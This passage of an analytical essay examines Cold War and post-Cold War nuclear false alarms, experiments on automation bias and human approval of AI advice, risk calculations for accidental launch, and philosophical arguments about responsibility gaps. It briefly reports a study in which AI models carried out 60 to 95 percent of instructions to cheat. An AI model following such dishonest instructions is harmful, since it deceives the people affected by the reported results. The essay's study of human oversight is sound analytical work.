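Writers also disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The BBC describes retaliation as Soviet protocol and calls it almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig, in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), says the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before retaliating. If Soviet commanders followed the same rule in 1983, Petrov's superiors had time to find the mistake, and their ground radars would have shown no warheads.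 His decision was good, but others could probably have caught the error after him.

Petrov thought his colleagues would have passed the alarm on if one of them had been in his place, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. If he was right, this check depended on who was on duty.

### January 1995: a possible exception

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had sent notice of the launch, but it never reached the Russian radar crews, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* explains that a Russian computer compared the radar data with its stored records and identified the rocket as a US Trident missile. Russian officers had reason to fear even one missile, because a warhead exploding high in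 the atmosphere could blind their radars before a larger attack. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have led them to dismiss this threat.

This is the only one of the four alarms that may have involved a head of state. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his defense minister and generals. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian nonproliferation expert, said in Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev* that the information reached the national leadership.

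Ten years after the event, Podvig wrote in a PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the day after. The Russian newspaper Kommersant had suggested at the time that the scene was meant to remind the world of Russia's nuclear weapons after the war in Chechnya had damaged the country's military image.

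Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he may not have been the one who caught the error. None of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected describes him overruling his officers. In one, he did not hurry, and the military soon reported that the rocket was not approaching Russia. Officers at the radar station separately told a newspaper that they had quickly seen it heading toward Spitsbergen, an Arctic island. The American arms control expert Joseph Cirincione, however, wrote that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin to launch and that Yeltsin had concluded the radars were wrong.

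So the 1995 alarm may have traveled unusually far, but the same kind of people probably identified the mistake as in other cases. If Yeltsin contributed, he did so by giving his officers enough time.

### The person this evidence supports

In all four cases, the doubt came mainly from people whose job was to assess the warning. They compared it with other sensors, with the rocket's course, or with what they knew about the system and the enemy. These cases support keeping analysts and duty officers in the first minutes of the process, with data from outside the system they are checking and the authority to reject its conclusion. Hart and Goldwater made the related recommendation that the people who decide whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it.

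The record contains much less evidence about presidents, partly because the system was designed to involve them last. Officers called the president only if a threat persisted, so a president rarely had an error to catch. Carter never had to judge a false alarm, although he might have done it very well.

In November 1979, a simulated attack looked real on NORAD's display, and officers rejected it because they could also see the satellite and radar data. A leader giving nominal final approval would have needed that data too, because the display alone would have given him no good grounds for doubt.

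### The alarms that ended well

All four alarms ended without a launch, but this is weak evidence that people reliably catch errors. If people had only a 50% chance of catching each error, they would catch four in a row one time in sixteen.

Survivorship bias makes the problem worse. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no records and no one to study them. Anyone able to study the record will therefore find mostly successes, whether people are very reliable or have just been lucky. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the danger mathematically, treating false alarms as random events that leaders might misinterpret. The official counts help estimate how often alarms occur, but not how likely a leader would be to act on a serious one.

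The record does include smaller mistakes. In June 1980 officers started bomber engines twice and convened a senior conference about data that NORAD had already called false. None of this came close to a launch, but it shows that people can recognize an error and still act on it.

The circumstances may also have been favorable. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension in 1979 made officers skeptical from the start, although the Archive describes relations then as already difficult. The 1983 alarm is some evidence against this explanation, since Petrov rejected it in a very tense year.

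The records show clearly how officers found the errors. Blank sensor displays gave them a reason to doubt the alarms, but we cannot calculate how often such a reason would be enough.

### Alarms that people caused

People also caused some of the errors. In March 1980 an operator made a mistake with a switch, which caused a satellite station in Australia to transmit test data as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A general was supervising the test, and the team spotted the problem at once. The day before, a computer had classified a simulated target as real without any similar operator error.

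Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure behind the November 1979 alarm and that it might have been human error, computer error or both. The familiar story that a technician loaded the wrong tape is therefore uncertain. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. The missing launch notice in 1995 was another human failure.

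These cases mean that adding people to the chain does not in itself make it safer. They do not cancel out the cases in which people caught errors, because different people were involved. A state could automate more of its testing and still keep officers to assess warnings.

### Could AI raise fewer false alarms?

Better equipment could have prevented some of these alarms without human insight. After June 1980, NORAD stopped including missile counts in its line-test messages and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the original data. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both angles at once. Forden largely credits space-based sensors with ending three of the four alarms. Officers had to read those sensors, but a computer can easily detect that one display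 shows 200 missiles and another shows none.

Supporters of AI in early warning go further, arguing that a system trained on years of sensor data could compare every source at once and learn to recognize rare natural effects, leaving officers with fewer alarms and more time for each. Such a system would have some data to learn from. Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 Russia had built up an "enviable database" of natural phenomena that could help in designing new warning networks. France, Britain and the United States complained more generally that the UN resolution neglected AI's potential benefits.

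Fewer false alarms would also make people less likely to ignore a real one, a danger Brown worried about in 1980. Designers have to balance false alarms against missed launches, since a system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to harmless events. A more accurate system could reduce both errors.

No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so an AI system would have to learn what one looks like from tests and simulations. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a simulation, and a system that judged only the pattern on NORAD's display might have classified it as real. Software that also checked the satellites would have done better, for the same reason the officers did. The computer in 1995 made a different error by matching an unfamiliar rocket to the closest threat in its records.

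In June 1980 the random numbers looked absurd, and officers could call NORAD to ask about them. Podvig imagines an AI-generated assessment in place of those numbers. He points out that a call might not help if NORAD did not know how the system had produced the assessment. Such an assessment could also look coherent even if it were wrong.

The effect of adding AI therefore depends largely on where it is placed in the warning system. If it combined all the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, it might prevent another false alarm like the one in June 1980, but officers would lose the separate displays that exposed that error. Designers could keep those displays alongside the AI's assessment, but officers would still need the time and inclination to check them, and automation bias might make them less likely to do so.

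## Experiments on people who approve what a machine proposes

The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 checked separate sensor displays. Such cases are too few to show how often people check other evidence when a machine gives a confident answer. Researchers can stage similar situations thousands of times, plant wrong answers, and count how many people accept them. They have also measured whether people feel responsible for what a machine does on their behalf.

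### Automation bias in a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether the plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

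Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

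Changing an answer on the machine's advice was often sensible, however, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. These figures are therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who is misled by one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) directly counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total, when nobody could make the mistake. When the AI was wrong,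 the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

Kahn and her colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and public experience of AI changed a lot in that time.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though the description had no connection in the experiment with whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, but it looks less reassuring for nuclear warning than they suggest. A leader who reads "high confidence" on a screen would be relying on the same sort of label, and the Soviet system in 1983 gave its false alert the highest reliability rating.

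People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both cadets and civilians kept their first answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues concede that this is a rough measure of distrust, since some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy is to make people reach their own view before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with imaginary criminal cases. Participants read witness statements and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty. One group saw an AI's assessment first and had to confirm or modify it before giving their own judgment. The other group judged first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. In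 a third of the cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the witness statements.

Having people judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment seemed at first to work well. In an experiment with 150 people, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's error judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But after the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment, only 43% of them gave a correct final answer, compared with 34% of the other group. That difference was not statistically significant. Agudo and her colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence in each case. About 30% of each group corrected all three of the AI's errors.

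In the first experiment, the AI's error mostly made people unsure. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted it outright. There were three possible answers, so 67 others must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt, which the researchers counted as wrong.

A leader in the loop who has that uncertainty can stop a nuclear launch by withholding approval, but an equally unsure officer on the loop, who would have to intervene to stop the launch, might let it go ahead.

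People at work may be more compliant than people in experiments. Agudo and colleagues modeled their procedure on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. Some of that agreement is surely justified, because the system must also correctly rate many prisoners as low-risk. Still, the order of steps cannot explain all of it, because most laboratory participants who followed the same order did not accept the AI's errors. Routine, workload or fear of blame might account for the rest.

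The researchers suggest letting a person decide first, using the AI for a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else. In a warning center, analysts could record a judgment from the sensor data before the AI's assessment appears, and a commander could then see both. This would take time, but early in the chain, before the president has only two or three minutes left.

A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people an AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and it made no apparent difference whether the AI raised false alarms or missed real cases. The researchers think participants may not have distinguished between the two kinds of error, whereas officers watching for a nuclear attack certainly would.

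### When a person improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a nuclear approver would.

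The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with one team's work on two tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is likely because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

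These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If an AI became better than any analyst at judging sensor data, the average result would count against letting a person overrule it.

That conclusion does not directly apply to a launch decision, because most of the experiments counted every wrong answer as a loss. A person who can only block a launch might stop a false one or mistakenly stop a response to a real attack, but cannot cause a false launch. A state that fears a false launch far more than a missed attack could reasonably keep such a person even if average accuracy fell.

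The pooled results may also understate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The researchers call the evidence tentative because few experiments varied the feedback directly.

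Warning officers do get some feedback, because they assess many harmless launches and heat sources each year and soon learn what each one was. Presidents get almost none, so an AI's explanation might make them more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

### How much an approver can add

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the approver's information matters more than their presence. Suppose the chance of a real attack on each occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions without an attack.

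Over ten million occasions, there would be 1,000 real attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 10,989 alarms would be real. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones.

Now add a check, and act only on the alarms that pass it.

| Check added to the first sensor | Real attacks that pass | False alarms that pass | Chance that an alarm is real |
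|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| A person rereads the same sensor's output | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | about 940 | about 200 | 82% |
| A person approves 95% of alarms, true or false | about 940 | about 9,500 | 9% |

The second sensor in the table detects 95% of attacks and gives false alarms on 2% of occasions. It is worse than the first on both counts, yet it raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to 82% because its errors have different causes. A person who rereads the first sensor's output sees the same alarm whether or not an attack is under way, and so learns nothing new. The calculation assumes that this person has no knowledge from outside the sensor data, such as Petrov's belief that nobody would attack with only five missiles.

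The person who approves 95% of alarms blocks as many responses to real attacks as the second sensor does, but cuts false launches by only 5%, compared with 98% for the sensor. This person represents the leader whose final approval is nominal. The 95% figure is plausible, since officials agree with RisCanvi about 97% of the time. Davidovic (2022) points out in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* that developers may even adjust a display during testing until operators accept what it recommends.

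An approver with separate evidence could do much better. In Agudo's first experiment, participants had the witness statements and accepted about 17% of the AI's errors. If an approver accepted 17% of false alarms and 95% of real ones, the chance that an approved alarm was real would rise to about 36%.

Both sensors might share a weakness, such as a faulty computer that processes their data. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that set off both, the 82% would fall to 44%. The assumed odds of an attack matter just as much. In a severe crisis, a leader might put them at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and a single alarm from the first sensor would then be 91% likely to be real. How far to trust an alarm therefore depends partly on a political judgment that no sensor can supply, and a leader who overestimates the danger will also trust the alarm too much.

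### A maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. He means overrides by an operator who has very little time and "no more information than the system itself possesses". He wants commanders and officials to choose the balance between missed threats and false alarms when they design the system, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. He presents no data, but the second row of the table supports his point about information.

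Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, apply similar thinking to nuclear weapons. They propose that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could then arrange its people and machines as it liked, provided the whole system stayed within the limit.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mainly prescribed safety features. After a 1975 study estimated the probability of reactor accidents, they gradually moved toward requiring measurable results. By 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In the regulator's skydiving example, a rule of this kind would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

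Analysts would use an event tree to estimate the risk of a launch. They would start with something that could go wrong, such as an AI reporting missiles that do not exist, and estimate the probability that each safeguard fails to stop the error. They would multiply these probabilities to get the risk from that starting point, then add the risks from all the starting points to get the total.

Suppose false information enters the system twice a year, close to NORAD's estimate from around 1980, and that three independent safeguards each miss one error in 100. The risk of an accidental launch is then 1 in 500,000 per year, twenty times the proposed limit. If a person who approves 95% of alarms replaces one of those safeguards, the risk rises to about 1 in 5,000. Unlike a numerical limit, a pledge to keep a human in the loop would treat these two systems alike.

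No state could confirm from experience that a risk is as low as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, so the figure would depend on the estimates for each safeguard and on whether the safeguards fail independently. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods don't handle human and organizational failures well. They accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

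States would also have to agree on what to count. A state could meet the limit by making its weapons very hard to launch, which would satisfy the "never" in "always/never" but not the "always". The proposal does not specify an acceptable probability of failing to respond to a real attack, and military planners would probably ask for one.

### Whether approvers feel responsible

An approver who feels responsible will presumably examine a proposal more carefully before accepting it. But most of the evidence comes from people who instructed a machine rather than approving what it proposed.

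In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. Honesty fell further as the instructions became less explicit, to about 50% when people chose the machine's training data and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

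Approving a strike is different because the approver has a specific proposal to read. Someone who reads a list of targets and the expected deaths cannot easily claim ignorance. But a president who picks an option from the black book by its title is more like the person with the dial. The experiment suggests that an approver should have to see what an option would do.

Köbis and his colleagues also asked people to carry out instructions to cheat. The participants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying earned them money. Four AI models from 2023 and 2024 complied with about 60% to 95%. This result is more relevant to launch crews than to approvers. Replacing the crews with machines might remove people who would refuse. However, the military selects and trains its crews to follow valid orders, so they could refuse much less often than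 paid volunteers.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports another experiment, in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who involved an AI gave away less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it.

Psychologists study a related feeling, the sense of agency, the experience of causing something to happen. They can measure it by asking people directly or by having them estimate the delay between an action and its result, which people who feel in control tend to judge as shorter. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* uses delay estimates and ratings of responsibility to compare people who chose freely whether to give someone a painful shock with people who acted on orders.

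According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give to a computer. A leader who authorizes a launch by answering a prompt on a screen might feel similarly detached from the result.

Results from military participants are more mixed. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who worked with AIs that differed in their "moral behavior". The cadets decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. The published version (2025) reports that their instinctive sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, while the responsibility they said they felt fell when they worked with either AI. An approver could therefore take a hard choice seriously and still feel that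 the machine shared the responsibility.

Refusing may also feel different to soldiers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they disobeyed to help someone. The researchers suggest that disobeying is a more complex decision for cadets and that they do not fully see it as their own.

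Other people still assign most of the responsibility to a decision-maker who follows advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a 100-point scale. When the decision-maker had followed the advice, a human adviser received about 38 points and an AI adviser about 35. An approver may thus feel less responsible for following an AI even though others still hold him or her mostly responsible.

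These advisers left the decision-maker free to do something else. *Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer to nominal final approval, because it varied how many actions a human overseer could choose from. The number of options strongly affected how morally responsible participants judged the overseer to be. It had a weaker effect on how responsible they judged the system, and no significant effect for the developer. It also affected how often the decisions were correct. So a study of overseers with several options may be weak evidence about someone who can only press "confirm". Such ratings cannot settle the philosophical question of whether the approver deserves the responsibility.

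### From students to nuclear crises

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually realistic experiment. For three months, 62 US military cadets trained in a simulated command center with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, where every option meant four to six million deaths. After the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human assistants. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

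The cadets may have changed their minds so easily because nothing depended on the answer. The study also lacked a comparison group that received no advice, so some might have changed because the researchers asked again. Even so, the result is a reason to show a leader competing recommendations together, as Tossell and his colleagues propose.

The choice of participants may matter less than expected. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, although the West Point cadets did better than civilians. But cadets in their early twenties are better stand-ins for future warning officers than for a president. They also worked alone on the aircraft task, while a nuclear decision involves a conference of advisers who may correct one another or all defer to what the same screen shows.

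Another difference is how often the machine is wrong. In these experiments it erred in a third or a half of cases, so participants had good reason to be wary. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore be too ready to trust a warning system that had worked well for years. But every alarm of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, and officers know it, so they may be far more suspicious than the volunteers who looked at pictures of aircraft.

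In combat, people have both trusted automated systems that were wrong and rejected one that was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people, in units whose practice was to leave the automated settings on. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the US cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. The laboratory studies are therefore a poor guide to how often a person approving a machine's nuclear proposals would be wrong, or even to whether that person would trust the machine too much or too little. They are more useful for comparing arrangements, such as whether an analyst sees the raw data or only the AI's conclusion.

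Military commands could get better evidence by inserting false alarms into exercises with their own warning crews and recording who notices. They would need to keep the exercise off the live system, as the alarm of November 1979 showed.

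## Moral arguments about responsibility for a nuclear launch

Exercises with planted false alarms could show how often warning crews miss an error, but whether anyone deserves blame for a launch that follows is a moral question they could not settle. Some people with nuclear experience are sure that someone must be responsible. Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who commanded a nuclear mission wing, wrote in Stars and Stripes in 2025 that the president must bear the moral weight of nuclear use, "accountable to God, the American people, and world history".

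Philosophers have made this idea more precise, first for machines in general and then for robotic weapons. Their version needs some changes before it applies to a nuclear launch.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives. This is easy to apply to most machines, because the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker.

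Machines that learn do not fit this division, because their behavior keeps changing after they are built. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer did not program this behavior and could not have predicted it. Engineers cannot read a neural network the way they can read a list of rules, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Nobody therefore had enough control over the elevator for us to blame them fairly for the delay.

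Matthias thought that human supervision would often fail too, because a supervisor cannot really oversee a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. A leader who approves a launch based on an AI's assessment of radar data could face both problems.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, though it has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear. The programmers may have warned buyers that it could choose the wrong targets. If the aircraft has also learned from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

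We blame commanding officers when their artillery shells land off target because they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow argues that this reasoning does not extend to an aircraft that chooses its own target, since we would be punishing the officer for a decision that someone or something else made. He also rejects holding the aircraft itself responsible, because he thinks punishment requires an offender whose suffering could move us. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

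Combined, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could understand and control.
3. The makers and users of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot predict or control its choices.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

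Sparrow gives two reasons for the opening premise. The first is that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. The second is that we cannot prosecute war crimes for which nobody is responsible, which has disastrous effects on how people fight.

The premise about prediction and control might not hold for a nuclear launch system. A crude device could fire missiles whenever its sensors register nuclear explosions on home territory. Whoever switches it on knows what it will do, so it leaves no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The gap is more likely with an AI that assesses warnings or recommends strikes in ways nobody can trace, even if a person makes the final decision. Sparrow raises this problem with the example of a fighter pilot who relies on an AI display to tell friend from foe. He asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible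 if the display were wrong.

### Is there really a gap?

Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for the ship even while she is asleep. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that the same principle covers military AI. He points out that an AI system, like a rifle, has no intentions, and that intent has always belonged to the people who authorize force. If a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility in his view moves to the earlier stage when commanders decide what it may attack and within what limits. Unpredictability doesn't excuse them, because they have a duty to foresee the effects of their weapons. Under that duty, it is already wrong to use a weapon that nobody understands.

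This answers part of Sparrow's worry well. An officer who knowingly uses an unpredictable system is to blame for taking the risk, even if the particular deaths were beyond the officer's control. The answer is less convincing for the American nuclear chain, which many people have built over decades and each president inherits. If flawed warning software led to a mistaken launch, the people who had accepted the risk might be spread across several administrations and companies, each with a small share of the decision. A navy can also have a rule of dismissing captains to keep others careful, without settling whether a dismissed captain deserves moral blame.

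Champagne and Tonkens suggest a more direct solution, "blank check" responsibility, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do, even without any other connection to the result, so every launch would have a responsible person. But agreeing to answer for a launch does not make someone guilty of it, just as a woman who promises to pay for whatever her neighbor's dog destroys does not become guilty of letting it loose.

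Another reply, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that Sparrow's argument is incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. His position does have some tension in it. If the aircraft's choices are real enough to release its commander from blame, we might expect the aircraft to deserve the blame, and if they are not real choices, the commander seems to be responsible. Sparrow addresses this by comparing the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that a commander does not fully control but understands too little to be fully responsible for them.

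A nuclear launch also weakens the objection that the responsibility gap is real but unimportant, because a single launch could start a war that no insurer could cover. Matthias concedes that societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault and share the cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts such cases in war too, and objects only to weapons that typically produce them.

The responsibility argument faces a harder challenge if an automated system would halve the chance of a mistaken launch. Rejecting that system so that there will be a person to blame means accepting a greater risk of killing millions. Filler similarly argues that commanders in general do not avoid guilt by refusing to use AI that would spare civilians. Unless human responsibility also makes decisions safer, it would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify the extra risk.

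### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", intended to prevent responsibility gaps. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains both. The conditions apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, not just the software.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for it. An institution cannot satisfy tracing by picking someone to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a test driver sat inside. Tracing would have required the responsible person to have suitable training and a technically feasible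 way to act.

In January 1995, the rocket was heading away from Russia, which was a good reason not to launch, and the Russian chain of command responded to it. In June 1980, American officers kept escalating after NORAD had judged the data false, so a system staffed by people briefly failed to track a reason that some of them already knew. Software could have tracked both reasons. The tracking condition therefore does not require a person at any particular point, although it may be hard to meet without one.

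Tracing requires a person, but not necessarily the one who gives final approval. An officer who tested the warning software for years could meet this requirement better than a president who first hears of the software's weaknesses during an attack. A president could come closer to meeting it by learning in peacetime how the system tends to fail and by practicing the decision.

Kozlovski's main concern is that the reasons do not always favor one option. A leader choosing between retaliating at once and waiting may find strong reasons on both sides and no common scale for weighing them. A machine could still pick one, by a fixed rule or at random. But if the reasons do not settle the choice, it seems more important that it belongs to someone who will stand behind it.

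### Answering for a decision and owning it

Kozlovski also uses an invented manager, Herbert, to separate several meanings of responsibility. In one version, Herbert turns down a job applicant on the advice of accredited software, without knowing that it is biased against Black women. He had the final say, so the company can demand an explanation from him. But Baum and colleagues, whom Kozlovski cites, argue that he is not to blame for the discrimination, because he had no access to the software's reasoning.

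Responsibility for a nuclear launch can similarly mean either answerability or ownership. A person is answerable if they can be identified and must account for the decision, even if they did not understand or control it. Ownership is more demanding because it requires a person who understands the act, could refuse and decides for their own reasons.

A nominal final approval makes a leader answerable for a launch, since everyone on the call knows who said yes, but it does not give the leader ownership of the decision. The leader in the earlier example had no realistic chance of refusing and no reason to launch except what was on the screen.

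Such a leader may end up as a liability sponge, a role that M.C. Elish also calls a "moral crumple zone". The human absorbs the blame to protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Filler worries that blame will fall on operators who had no practical way to intervene, while senior leaders plead ignorance. He describes AI as a potential "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorized rather than as their own act.

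The final approver of a nuclear launch is also the most senior person, so the public might blame a president for a failure that began years earlier in a software contract, or the president might blame the machine. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that leaders who mistake AI for something that reasons and deliberates may feel that it can take responsibility in their place.

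### Roger Fisher's volunteer

In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the nuclear launch code be kept in a small capsule next to a volunteer's heart instead of in a briefcase. The volunteer would accompany the president and carry a butcher knife. To launch nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wanted the president to look at someone and "realize what death is" (reproduced in Wellerstein, 2012, *The Heart of Deterrence*).

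The proposal might change the president's understanding of the act. As Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* observes, nothing in the present system forces a president to consider the moral weight of a launch. The proposal would not add to answerability, because the president is already the identifiable person who gives the order. It would not help with false alarms either, because killing the volunteer would not show whether the missiles on the screen are real.

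Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that the president might never push the button. But if a president would kill tens of millions of distant people and not one in the same room, the distance may be what distorts his judgment. The objection still has some force, because a president with good reasons to retaliate might be physically unable to stab an innocent person, while a cruel one might do it easily. Fisher's test would make it harder to ignore what a launch means, but passing it would not prove that the president had decided well.

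Wellerstein also describes a letter from the mid-1980s in which the physicist and Nobel laureate Owen Chamberlain suggested that the 200 most powerful people in each superpower each send a relative to live in the other as a hostage. Chamberlain himself called the idea a gimmick. His plan would give leaders a personal stake in avoiding war, whereas Fisher's would make them face what they were ordering. A leader who held back only to save a grandchild would hardly be taking moral responsibility for the decision.

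### If few people survive to judge

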